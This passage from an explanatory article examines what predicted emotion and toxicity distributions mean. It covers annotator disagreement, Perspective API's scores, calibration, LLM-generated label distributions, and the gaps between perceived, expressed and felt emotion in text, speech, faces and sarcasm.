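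The annotators whose ratings matter most may also have to read the most abuse. Suppose a pool of 1,000 annotators includes 50 members of a targeted group, and a team wants three ratings for each of 10,000 posts about that group. If the whole pool shares the work, each person rates 30 posts. If only members of the group do it, each rates 600 posts, many of them attacks on people like themselves.

Mohammad recommends warning annotators about distressing material, limiting how much each person sees and offering psychological help. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues add that collecting minority opinions may unduly burden the group if it doesn't get a better service in return. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein suggest using a model's predictions to identify the posts for which a team most needs the community's judgement, which could reduce the workload. But if the model wrongly predicts that the group would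 agree with the majority, the team may never ask the group.

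## What the numbers in a predicted distribution mean

The model produces numbers such as "anger 0.6, sadness 0.2, neutral 0.2", regardless of how the developer chooses and weights the votes. People can interpret "anger 0.6" in at least four ways, and each interpretation needs different evidence to support it.

| Reading | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| 60% of annotators would say anger | More annotators' votes on the same message |
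| There is a 60% chance that the writer is angry | Information about what the writers of such messages felt |
| The writer's anger is at 60% of full strength | Ratings of how strong the anger is |
| The model is 60% sure of its answer | A record of how often the model's answers are right |

Training on soft labels only supports reading a predicted 0.6 for "angry" as an estimate of the share of annotators who would choose that label. The loss compares the prediction with the vote shares, not with what the writer felt. Suppose 60% of annotators label each of 100 messages angry. Training produces the same model and the same prediction of 0.6 whether 90 of the writers were angry or only 30, because the votes are the same.

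Vote shares don't measure the strength of an emotion either. All five annotators may label a mildly irritated message as angry, which gives anger a soft label of 1. A furious but sarcastic message may get only two of the five votes, or 0.4. A developer who wants to measure strength has to ask annotators to rate it, as *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) did for toxicity. Participants rated 53% of the comments "not toxic", 39% "slightly" or "moderately" toxic and 8% "very" or "extremely" toxic. They disagreed in some way about 85% of the comments, so severity ratings also vary between annotators.

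The model's certainty is also separate from the probabilities it predicts. If thousands of similar messages in the training data split annotators 60/40, 0.6 is a firm prediction of a divided vote. But a model can output 0.6 for a message unlike anything it has seen, and then the number is closer to a guess.

Even as a statement about annotators, 0.6 holds only under the conditions in which they voted. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) defines the share as the probability that an annotator drawn at random from a given pool picks the class, under specific guidelines and with specific information and a specific list of classes. Changing any of these can change the share. If the developer adds "annoyance" to the list and two of the three people who chose anger prefer it, anger falls from 0.6 to 0.2, although nobody has changed their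 mind about the message.

### Perspective API

Perspective API, the toxicity detector that Sap and colleagues compared with their annotators, is a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. It gives each comment a score between 0 and 1. Its documentation mixes several of these interpretations of the score.

Perspective API's home page, *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online*, describes the score as the likelihood that someone will perceive the text as toxic. A GitHub user quoted a more specific passage of documentation, which explains that a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. The user was asking whether another classifier's scores were probabilities of this kind or measured how toxic the text was.

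Other wording makes it easy to mistake a score for a measure of severity. Google's tutorial *Get started with Perspective API* reports that a comment received "a score of 0.9 out of 1.0", which sounds like a severity rating. But Perspective API has a separate score for "severe toxicity", so the main score can't be meant as one. When MIT Technology Review tried an early version, "Trump sucks" scored 96% and "race war now" scored 24%. These scores make no sense as a ranking of severity. They may also be poor estimates of readers' reactions, since many people would presumably object to a call for a race war.

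The guidance also describes the score as the model's confidence. In a copy on Modsys's website, a score of 0.9 means that 9 out of 10 people would consider a comment toxic, while scores from 0.3 to 0.7 mark comments "about which the model is uncertain". In VentureBeat's *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity*, a Jigsaw engineer likewise said that mid-range scores indicate low confidence. Reading the score as confidence conflicts with reading it as a share of people. If half of all readers would find a comment toxic, a score of 0.5 is exactly right, and the model may have good grounds for it.

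In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective API. They conclude that its scores do not match how severe a comment is, how much annotators agree, or how common toxicity is. One reason is that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic.

Suppose half the comments in a dataset are toxic, and 90% of the comments that score 0.9 are toxic, which is odds of 9 to 1. On a forum where only 10% of comments are toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1. If the comments are otherwise similar, the odds for a score of 0.9 become 9 × 1/9, or 1 to 1, so only half of the forum's comments with that score are toxic. Neither percentage is the share of readers who would find a particular comment toxic. In the dataset, for example, all readers might agree that the 90% are toxic and the other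 10% are not.

Annotators and users saw different definitions. Jigsaw's public definition covers comments that are both rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, either one was enough under the annotation instructions.

Jigsaw also retrained the model without numbering the versions, so the same text could score differently from one year to the next. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which researchers rescored a standard set of prompts. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, and a published ranking of 37 language models changed.

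Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day. Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests after February. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers will still be able to study those scores after the shutdown, but they won't be able to rerun the model.

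### How precisely a few votes measure the share

If three of five annotators choose anger, the best estimate of the share in the whole pool is 0.6, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.95. The interval leaves out shares that would make the observed vote too surprising. Three or more of five annotators would choose anger only about 2.5% of the time if the true share were 0.15, and three or fewer would do so about as rarely if it were 0.95.

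| Votes for anger | Observed share | 95% interval for the true share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.15–0.95 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.26–0.88 |
| 12 of 20 | 0.60 | 0.36–0.81 |
| 60 of 100 | 0.60 | 0.50–0.70 |

These intervals assume that the annotators are a random sample of the pool. They say nothing about people outside it.

Small samples can also make contested items look settled. If the pool is evenly divided between anger and sadness, three annotators will all agree a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³). Even if 90% of the pool would choose anger, three annotators will split 27% of the time, making the item look more contested than it is.

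These errors don't cancel out when researchers measure disagreement. If a pool of annotators is evenly divided between two labels, anyone guessing a random annotator's answer will be wrong 50% of the time. With three votes per item, the minority gets one vote on three-quarters of items and none on the rest, so its average share is 25%. A researcher who treats the vote shares as the pool's true shares would therefore estimate the unavoidable error at 25% instead of 50%.

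A model's prediction for one message can be more precise than the votes on that message, because the model also learns from votes on similar messages. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* found that about six labels per image were enough to improve training, although an earlier study had used about 50. But the precision depends on whether the model groups the right messages together, and developers can't check that for a particular message if it has only three votes.

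### Disagreement that remains and uncertainty that data can remove

If annotators split 60/40 because they interpret a message differently, asking 1,000 more people will measure the split more precisely but won't remove it. Researchers call this irreducible, or aleatoric, uncertainty. Reducible, or epistemic, uncertainty comes from a lack of data, such as too few votes on a message or too few similar messages in training.

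Disagreement among annotators is "irreducible" only given the information they had. They might all agree if they could hear the writer's voice or read the earlier conversation.

Researchers can estimate the two parts by training several versions of a model and comparing their predictions. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction, here in bits. The irreducible part is the average entropy of the individual versions' predictions. The rest comes from disagreement among the versions, which more training data should reduce.

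| Probability of anger from two versions | Average | Total | Irreducible | Reducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 0.95 and 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.42 |

A user who sees only "anger 0.6" can't tell whether both versions predict a divided vote or one predicts near-unanimity for anger and the other a clear majority against it.

Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, applied this calculation to GoEmotions. They kept RoBERTa fixed and sampled 30 versions of its final layer. They checked whether the emotions with the highest estimated irreducible uncertainty were also those annotators disagreed about most.

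Training on vote shares gave a correlation of 0.49 across 23 emotions, with a wide 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.78. The correlation fell to 0.34 on the final test data. Training on majority labels gave higher correlations (0.56 and 0.42), so this result doesn't support using soft labels.

Predicting disagreement about individual texts is harder. *Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2025) compared models' uncertainty with the spread of annotators' votes on emotion, sentiment and hate-speech data. The best method that used only majority labels averaged several separately trained models. Its correlations were about 0.2 for emotion and sentiment and lower for hate speech. Models trained on vote shares reached 0.29 to 0.38. The votes themselves must be part of the reason the correlations are low, since the emotion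 texts had an average of only 2.8 annotators each. Still, the results fit Bazaid and Zubiaga's finding that models struggled to tell contested Arabic comments from unanimous ones.

Collecting more votes doesn't remove annotators' mistakes. If one vote in ten is a random click between two classes, the share of "angry" votes for a text that everybody would call angry approaches 0.95 instead of 1 as more people vote. Chew and colleagues propose a test of whether labels behave like noisy readings of one shared answer or like stable individual answers. The remaining split shows real differences between annotators only in the second case.

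### How much error is unavoidable?

The HateXplain results showed that disagreement among annotators limits how often any model can match them. When annotators split 60/40 on a text, even the best prediction fails to match 40% of them. Averaged over a dataset, these unavoidable errors give the lowest error rate possible for any model working from the same text.

Inoshita's August 2026 study estimated this floor for GoEmotions after merging its emotions into seven broad classes. Using the same votes to estimate the floor and score the model would be circular, so Inoshita split each comment's annotators into two groups, using one group's votes to estimate the floor and the other's to score a widely used RoBERTa classifier.

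The classifier gave a different answer from the annotators 38.8% of the time. The most cautious estimate of the lowest achievable error rate was 15.0%, which would make 39% of the classifier's error unavoidable. In other settings the unavoidable share was as low as about 34%, and Inoshita claims only that it is at least about 33%.

Estimates of the floor from other standard methods ranged from 38% to 103% of the error. A figure above 100% would mean that the classifier's error was below the minimum possible, and Inoshita treats it as a sign that the floor was overestimated or that test labels leaked into training. Depending on the method, one could therefore conclude from the same data either that the classifier is already as good as possible or that a better one could avoid 60% of its errors. Much of the difference comes from how each method corrects for having only 3.4 annotators per comment.

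The estimated floor also depends on how much disagreement is error, and treating all disagreement as real ambiguity makes the estimate too high. In a dataset on irony, Inoshita estimated that about a quarter of the votes were noise. Allowing for this lowered the estimated floor from 0.21–0.26 to a cautious 0.14, close to the figure for offensive language.

A low error floor for a single emotion can reflect how rare the label is, rather than how easy the emotion is to recognise. The estimated floor for labelling grief is 0.3%, compared with 21.8% for "neutral". But only about 0.3% of the labels are grief, so a model that never predicted it would also be wrong about 0.3% of the time.

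None of these estimates measures what a writer felt. Inoshita presents the ceiling as a property of a dataset and its annotators, and warns that using it to determine a particular person's emotional state is "neither intended nor appropriate".

### Distributions from general-purpose language models

Some developers ask a language model the same question many times instead of asking annotators. If six of ten answers are "anger", they report 0.6. This number reflects how one model's answers vary, which depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. It would match the share of annotators who would choose "anger" only if the model's answers happened to vary in the same way as theirs.

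*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether language models capture uncertainty about emotion as well as emotion labels. The study used 2,000 comments from GoEmotions and 2,000 sentences from EmoBank, where people had rated emotion on numerical scales. Each of four models (GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B) answered 40 times per text, ten times at each of four temperatures, for a total of 640,000 responses. The study compared them with a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on GoEmotions.

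They measured the gap between the models' answers and the annotators' votes with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. They also checked whether a model's answers varied more on the texts that annotators disagreed about.

| Model | Divergence from annotators | Correlation with annotators' uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.30 | 0.47 |
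| Qwen3-8B | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.20 |

The general-purpose models did best on emotions with obvious vocabulary. Their correlations with annotators were 0.63 to 0.76 for gratitude, but only 0.10 to 0.15 for approval, which people often express indirectly. Three of the four models also chose disapproval 16 to 27 percentage points more often than annotators did.

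Inoshita and colleagues then adjusted the outputs using some of the human votes. The best adjustment reduced the divergence by 12–14% for three models but increased it for Qwen3-8B. None of the adjusted models came close to the fine-tuned model.

The comparison somewhat overstates the gap. Each GoEmotions comment had only three to five annotators, so even a perfect model would not score 0. If the annotator pool is evenly divided between two classes and a model predicts 0.5 for each, three random votes will still produce an average divergence of about 0.09. The fine-tuned model may also have trained on some of the test comments. The four general-purpose models were small and were given no examples, so larger current models may do better. The results are still good evidence against assuming that repeated answers reproduce human disagreement. Inoshita and colleagues advise against using them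 uncritically in place of annotators for sensitive work such as mental health monitoring.

### Calibrated to what?

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If an emotion model predicts "anger 0.6" for 1,000 messages, we could compare that 0.6 with several different frequencies.

| Compared with | The model is calibrated if |
|---|---|
| Annotators' votes | 60% of the votes on these messages are for anger |
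| Majority labels | Anger is the majority label on 600 of the messages |
| Writers' states | 600 of the writers were angry |

A model can pass one of these tests and fail the others. Suppose it assigns 60% to anger on each of 1,000 messages, and a large pool of annotators splits 60/40 in favor of anger on every one. The predictions match the votes perfectly, but they look far too low compared with the majority labels, which are anger for all 1,000 messages. The predictions could also match the votes even if only 300 of the writers were angry.

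Inoshita and Ueno saw this kind of conflict when they rescaled their model's predictions to fit the majority labels better. The model's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence in its top answer and how often that answer was right, fell from 0.193 to 0.079, but its divergence from the annotators' votes rose from 0.490 to 0.528. They recommend reporting both numbers. The trade-off isn't inevitable, because rescaling an ordinary set of five models trained on vote shares improved both numbers, to 0.078 and 0.470. These results are at least as good as the new method's on either measure.

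The difference between what a writer meant and what observers see is clearer with handwritten digits, because the writer's intention is on record. In an example from the May 2026 study *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, a person told to write a 7 produces something that most people read as a 1. The study's 480 annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits, and about six people judged each image. For about 3% of the ordinary digits, the annotators' most common answer differed from the original label. A model that learns their votes well will predict what observers see in these images, which may not be what the writer meant.

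Soft labels brought the models' predictions closer to the annotators' votes. For one small image model, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from those votes on contested digits fell from 1.66 with majority labels to 0.67 with soft labels. On digits that all the annotators agreed on, it hardly changed (0.175 with majority labels and 0.181 with soft labels). An average over all the images would have hidden this difference. The study used only digits and small models, so it is weak evidence about emotion in text.

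An average can hide differences between groups of people. Suppose a model predicts a 0.6 share of anger votes for each of 1,000 messages, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. Annotators choose anger in 65% of their votes on group A's messages and 40% on group B's. The overall share is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.60, so the model looks perfectly calibrated, but it overstates the share of anger votes on group B's messages by 20 percentage points.

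Perspective's scores varied widely between languages. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) found that a platform using it would moderate about four times as many tweets in German as in English translation. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* tested a harmless comment that ended "This is my story, as a gay man". It scored 30% in English, 71% in German and 5% in French. These tests compared translations with each other, not with readers' votes, so they can't show which language's scores were most accurate. But readers of the three languages are unlikely to differ that much about the comment.

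Checking calibration separately for each group would reveal such gaps, given enough votes on each group's messages. It would not reveal a prejudice the annotators share, because a model that reproduces the prejudice is calibrated to their votes.

### Is an imperfect distribution better than a single label?

Even with these limits, a defender of soft labels can argue that "anger 0.6, sadness 0.2, neutral 0.2" is more informative than "anger". The user can always recover the single label from the distribution, and also learns that other readings are likely.

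A predicted soft label is closer to the annotators' votes than a hard label whenever the model's error is smaller than the share of annotators in the minority. If 60% of the pool would choose anger, a hard label of 1 is off by 0.4, so even a prediction of 0.3, which is off by 0.3, is closer. On clear texts the minority is smaller, so a smaller error can make soft labels do worse than hard ones, as they usually did on the unanimous Arabic comments.

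A distribution is also useful if its uncertainty shows which answers need checking. Inoshita and Ueno tested how well their model's total uncertainty separated wrong answers from right ones, using the majority label as the correct answer. The AUROC was 0.70 (guessing gives 0.5), compared with 0.68 for simpler methods. That is enough to help a reviewer decide which messages to read first, but many errors would still have low uncertainty.

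The reply fails if the user wants to know whether the writer is angry, because both outputs predict what observers would say. The distribution may mislead more, since 0.6 looks like the probability that the writer is angry. A developer can reduce that risk by mentioning the annotators in the output, for example "about 6 in 10 of our annotators would probably label this message angry", and by stating how many votes per message the model was trained on.

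## Perceived emotion, felt emotion and intent

A model trained on annotators' votes can predict how observers would label a message, a voice or a face. Its users often want to know something else, such as how the person felt or what they plan to do. Suppose a manager cancels a waiter's shift at short notice, and she replies, "Fine. I'll sort it out myself." A label for this message could refer to any of four things, which can all differ.

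| What the label may refer to | In this example | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Felt emotion: what she felt | Disappointment | Her own report |
| Expressed emotion: what she meant to express | Calm acceptance | Her account of what she meant |
| Perceived emotion: what observers attribute to her | Anger | Readers' votes |
| Intent: what she meant to do | Swap shifts with a colleague | Her plans and what she does next |

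If four of five annotators read the message as angry, a soft label of 0.8 for anger is a fair record of perceived emotion but not of the waiter's feelings or plans.

Mohammad treats detecting felt, conveyed and perceived emotion as separate tasks for software. In Mohammad's view, the first is perhaps the most often misused, and systems can at best capture what people try to convey or what others perceive. The three are usually related, but measuring how closely requires data that records at least two of them for the same items.

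### Acted and heard emotion in Italian speech

In *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026) compared expressed and perceived emotion in Emozionalmente, a set of 6,902 Italian recordings. Its 431 speakers acted anger, disgust, fear, joy, neutrality, sadness and surprise on request, with 986 recordings of each. A pool of 829 listeners then judged the recordings, with five votes on each.

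Individual listeners named the requested emotion 66.4% of the time. The listeners' most common answer matched it for 79.1% of recordings, because voting cancels some individual mistakes. This match was best for neutrality (92%) and worst for fear (67%), and listeners most often confused fear with sadness and joy with surprise. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.476. Excluding votes that listeners had flagged for poor audio raised it only to 0.501, so poor audio explains little of the disagreement.

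| Listeners' votes | Recordings | Most common answer matches the requested emotion |
|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 1,792 | 100% |
| Four agree | 1,909 | 87.0% |
| Three agree | 2,070 | 66.3% |
| Tie for first place | 715 | 60.3% |
| Two agree, the others all differ | 416 | 48.1% |

Agreement among listeners was therefore a useful sign of which emotion the speaker was acting. The perfect match in the top row needs some caution, though, because the corpus may leave out recordings whose intended emotion no listener recognised. In about 250 recordings, four of the five listeners agreed on an emotion that the speaker had not been asked to act, so all five should sometimes have done so too.

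Giordano and colleagues then trained small classifiers on top of three pretrained speech models, which they kept fixed. The score is the share of recordings classified correctly, averaged over the seven emotions. The table gives each speech model's best single-layer result.

| Speech model | Trained and scored on the requested emotion | Trained and scored on listeners' most common answer |
|---|---|---|
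| XLS-R | 0.825 | 0.746 |
| HuBERT | 0.808 | 0.729 |
| WavLM | 0.807 | 0.739 |

Changing the reference lowered every score by 0.07 to 0.08 but hardly affected the ranking. HuBERT and WavLM swapped places, but only 0.001 had separated them in the first column. The two columns test different things, so the lower scores don't show that the models became worse at recognising emotion. Part of the drop comes from recordings on which the listeners tied. A fixed rule picked the "correct" answer for these, so a model that chose the other leading emotion was marked wrong. Classifiers trained on the listeners' most common answer were right on 92% of unanimous recordings and 48% of ties.

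The choice of training labels affected the predicted distributions more than the predicted top answers. When Giordano and colleagues scored the classifiers against the listeners' most common answer, average scores were nearly equal for training on requested emotions (0.739), most common answers (0.731) and vote shares (0.736). But the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted distributions and the listeners' votes, where lower is closer, was 1.67 for requested emotions, 1.22 for most common answers and 0.51 for vote shares. A developer who wants to predict how a voice will sound to a range of listeners therefore needs the listeners' votes.

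Neither kind of label records felt emotion. A speaker asked to act fear may have felt bored or embarrassed. Actors also try to make an emotion recognisable, while people in ordinary conversation often hide or soften theirs. The 79.1% figure may therefore overstate how well listeners recognise the emotions people express in everyday speech.

### Writers' labels and readers' labels

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, made a similar comparison with real messages. They asked 123 US social media users to upload posts they had written in the past year and mark the emotions in each, using the 28 GoEmotions labels. Six other people then labelled each of the 729 posts. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled the posts.

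The table compares each group's majority labels with the author's. Precision is the share of the group's labels that the author also chose, and recall is the share of the author's labels that the group also chose. All figures are averages over the emotions.

| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
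| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The language models found more of the authors' emotions than people did, with about the same precision, but about six in ten of the labels they assigned were not among those the author had chosen. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Majority voting probably understated how well the human readers did. On at least half the posts, the majority labels of the dissimilar readers included none of the author's emotions. With 28 labels available, three readers can each choose a different emotion, so that none has a majority. When readers were scored individually, similar and dissimilar readers did almost equally well (average F1 of 0.30 and 0.28). The difference was statistically significant but too small for shared demographics to solve the problem.

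Readers were best at identifying an author's emotion when the post named it, for example with "happy" or "thank you". They did badly on posts such as "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove", whose author had labelled it with love, excitement and optimism. Replies from Reddit discussions were also difficult, perhaps because readers couldn't see the rest of the conversation. Some authors chose "neutral" for posts with obvious emotional language.

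Li and colleagues present these results as evidence about authors' private states, but they asked authors only to mark the emotions "expressed in the post". Someone who wrote a cheerful post on a miserable day could correctly have marked it as joy. The study therefore shows a large gap between expressed and perceived emotion, but it does not measure the gap between perceived and felt emotion. Some of the authors' labels also looked careless, and Li and colleagues kept them because nobody else could establish what the author had meant.

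*Less Is More?* (Weber, Greschner and Klinger, 2026) tested whether information about a text's author helps readers who lack context, using 500 annotators and 250 ambiguous texts. One group saw only the text, while the other also saw demographic information about its author. This information did not improve the annotators' agreement with each other or with the study's reference labels, except on texts that left it unclear whether the emotion was positive or negative.

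Annotators also identified emotions more accurately when the correct answer fitted a gender stereotype. This is a reason for caution about demographic information in general, because a reader who knows the author's gender may fill gaps in the text with a stereotype. The result is compatible with the small advantage that Li and colleagues found for readers similar to the author, because readers who belong to a group may know something about how its members write that they can't learn from a line stating the author's age and gender.

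### What a face reveals

Much emotion software analyzes faces. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence for the common belief that people scowl when angry, smile when happy, and make other characteristic faces when disgusted, afraid, sad or surprised. For a scowl to identify anger, angry people must usually scowl, and people who are not angry must rarely do so. Both conditions must also hold across situations and cultures.

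The largest analysis in the review combined 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in only 22% of emotional episodes, and the figure for individual emotions ranged from 11% to 35%. The strength of the facial movement had an average correlation of 0.31 with measures of the emotion, so faces do carry some information about emotion.

Most studies do not report how often people make a facial expression without feeling the emotion associated with it, although that rate largely determines how strongly a scowl indicates anger. Suppose someone is angry 10% of the time and scowls during 22% of those moments.

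| How often the person scowls when not angry | Chance that a scowl means anger |
|---|---|
| 1% | 71% |
| 5% | 33% |
| 10% | 20% |

People also scowl when they concentrate or feel confused, so the rate could easily differ between a party and an exam.

Context can reverse the apparent meaning of a face. *Context Reconsidered* reproduces a close-up of a woman's face that seems to express something different once the viewer sees the full photograph. The woman is Serena Williams, triumphant after beating her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open.

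Evidence from other cultures depends partly on how researchers ask the question. When people match a posed face to a word from a short list, their answers tend to support the common belief that certain faces express the same emotions everywhere, but support weakens when they can answer freely. Barrett and colleagues describe a study of the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, who called scowling faces angry 65% of the time but often used the same word for frowning, gasping and nose-wrinkling faces. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* concludes that there is little evidence of universal emotion perception. In the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea, people read the wide-eyed, gasping face that supposedly shows fear as a threat.

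Defenders of universal expressions hold that each emotion has a typical pattern of movements, such as scowling in anger, but that people depart from it when they follow social rules, suppress a feeling or use a local "dialect" of expression. Barrett and colleagues reply that the variation is too large for these factors to explain.

*Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021) provides the main later evidence on the defenders' side. The researchers used a neural network to classify expressions in YouTube clips, about 6 million from 144 countries according to Technology Networks. Each expression tended to occur in particular contexts, such as weddings or sporting competitions, and these associations were 70% preserved across 12 world regions. Keltner told Yasmin Anwar of UC Berkeley that this supports Darwin's theory that facial expressions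 of emotion are universal.

The study is much larger than earlier ones and uses everyday behaviour instead of posed photographs. It is good evidence that people around the world use similar facial expressions on similar occasions. But an association between smiles and a context such as a wedding doesn't show what the guests feel, because a smiling guest may be happy, polite or heartbroken.

Other research since 2019 has supported the critics. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderately consistent and distinctive faces. In *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?* (2023), Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori described the question as still debated and argued for studying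 the whole body in context.

Software developers don't need to wait for the dispute to end, because Keltner, writing with a colleague in 2017, also denied that particular facial movements correspond one-to-one with experiences of emotion. Even if patterns hold across millions of clips, a system can have a high error rate when judging one person in one video. A system that also analysed voice, posture and surroundings might make fewer errors, but if its training labels came from observers, it would still learn to predict perceived emotion.

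### Intended and perceived meaning

Sarcasm is a convenient test of whether observers recognise what an author meant, because authors usually know whether they were being sarcastic. In Oprea and Magdy's *iSarcasm* (2019), authors labelled their own tweets and three other people labelled each tweet in the test set.

| Author's label | Most annotators saw sarcasm | Most annotators did not |
|---|---|---|
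| Sarcastic | 61 | 26 |
| Not sarcastic | 50 | 322 |

The annotators missed 30% of the sarcastic tweets, and 45% of the tweets they called sarcastic were sincere. Their votes still contained information about intent. The counts in the table give a Cohen's kappa of about 0.51 between the majority vote and the tweets' authors, higher than the agreement between any two annotators (0.36 to 0.39).

Intended and perceived sarcasm also differ in what predicts them. *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019) used tweets that annotators had labelled by hand, then relabelled them by whether they contained tags marking sarcasm. The two sets of labels differed widely. Information about an author's past behaviour helped predict the tags but not the annotators' judgements. Tags are an incomplete record of intent, since many people are sarcastic without announcing it,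 but the result is a reason to train and test separate models for intended and perceived sarcasm.

Asking more observers improves the estimate of perception but may not improve the guess about intent. As with majority votes on toxicity, a larger panel comes closer to the pool's prevailing opinion, right or wrong. If 60% of the pool would recognise what a tweet's writer meant, a majority of 101 annotators will almost always get it right, but if only 40% would, the majority will almost always get it wrong. In Emozionalmente, voting raised the match with the requested emotion because most listeners recognised most recordings. Voting could not correct the label for a recording of fear that most people heard as sadness, and a thousand more listeners would only have made the mistake look more certain. Giordano and colleagues make the general point that a perfectly reliable panel could still answer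 a different question.

When a dataset asks annotators whether an author meant to offend, their answers likewise record perceived intent. If outsiders mistake a friendly joke in dialect for a threat, asking them what the author intended will reproduce the mistake. Some uses don't depend on the author's intent. A platform can ban a slur whatever the poster meant, for example. But if a rule covers only deliberate abuse, readers' votes can't establish that someone broke it.

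Expertise doesn't remove this difficulty. If ten clinicians read a message and all conclude that its writer intends suicide, their agreement is a serious reason to contact the writer, but it doesn't measure the writer's intent. That requires evidence from outside the panel, such as a conversation about plans and access to means.

### Does the person have the last word?

If observers can be confidently wrong about someone's emotion, perhaps that person should decide what the emotion was. Inoshita (2026), in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, defends this position under the name "affective sovereignty". The term comes from an earlier 2026 proposal by Kim, which by Inoshita's account rested on ethical commitments such as autonomy. Inoshita tries to derive the same norm from the limits of measurement, in four steps:

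1. The "meaning" of an emotion in a text is the distribution of labels that a population of annotators would give it under fixed instructions.
2. Part of the spread in that distribution is irreducible, and a realistic number of votes can't determine it for a single text.
3. Nobody should treat a system's output as the authoritative answer about a quantity that the system can't recover in principle.
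4. The person who has the emotion knows most about its context, and wrong labels from outside can distort how people understand themselves. Final authority should therefore rest with that person by default.

Inoshita defends the third step with the example of a scale that measures to the nearest gram. Using it to settle a difference of half a gram would be a mistake, even though the scale isn't faulty. The principle is sensible, but the second step doesn't show that it applies, because more votes can still measure disagreement that they can't remove.

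Suppose 40% of a population would call a text confused, 40% disappointed and 20% neutral. Two randomly chosen annotators would then disagree 64% of the time (1 − 0.4² − 0.4² − 0.2²). The same calculation using the vote shares of five annotators gives only 51% on average, which is the underestimate that Inoshita describes. With 100 annotators, it gives 63% on average. Multiplying the five-vote figure by 5/4, a standard correction, removes the error on average, but the result for any one text remains imprecise. More votes would make it more precise, so the obstacle is the cost of collecting them.

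The definition in the first step causes a deeper problem. If the meaning of the waiter's message is the distribution of annotators' labels, the waiter has no special knowledge of it. She can't tell how a thousand strangers would label her message, so the principle in the third step would exclude her just as it excludes the software.

The argument works better if it concerns felt emotion from the start. No number of observers' votes measures felt emotion, and the person concerned has evidence that observers lack, including memories, bodily sensations and knowledge of what happened earlier that day. This version doesn't need the statistics of irreducible disagreement. It also applies to messages that all annotators label alike, since they can all choose anger and still be wrong about what the waiter felt. Inoshita would allow the software some limited authority in these cases.

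People can be wrong about their own emotions too. Barrett and colleagues note that self-reports depend on beliefs and on finding the right words, and that someone can have an emotion without being aware of it. A man may convince himself that he isn't jealous while his friends recognise a pattern he can't see. Inoshita answers that people's authority over their own emotions is procedural, which means they are responsible for interpreting their emotions in context, but their introspection isn't assumed to be infallible. That is a good reason to let the man correct a label in a database, even though his correction may be wrong.

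People may also conceal emotions they know they feel. An employee may deny being angry at a manager because admitting it would be risky. Treating that denial as final would record a falsehood. Overruling a denial with a model's score could expose something the employee had good reason to keep private, or attribute anger to someone who was telling the truth, and nobody can tell from the score which has happened.

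Infants can't describe what they feel, and people with alexithymia have difficulty putting emotions into words. A rule that gives people the final say on their own emotions offers no guidance when they can't report them, so carers have to rely on what they observe. Software may be a poor substitute for a carer here. Mohammad points out that emotion recognition research has largely ignored alexithymia and autism, and a model trained on how most people express themselves may misread people who express themselves differently.

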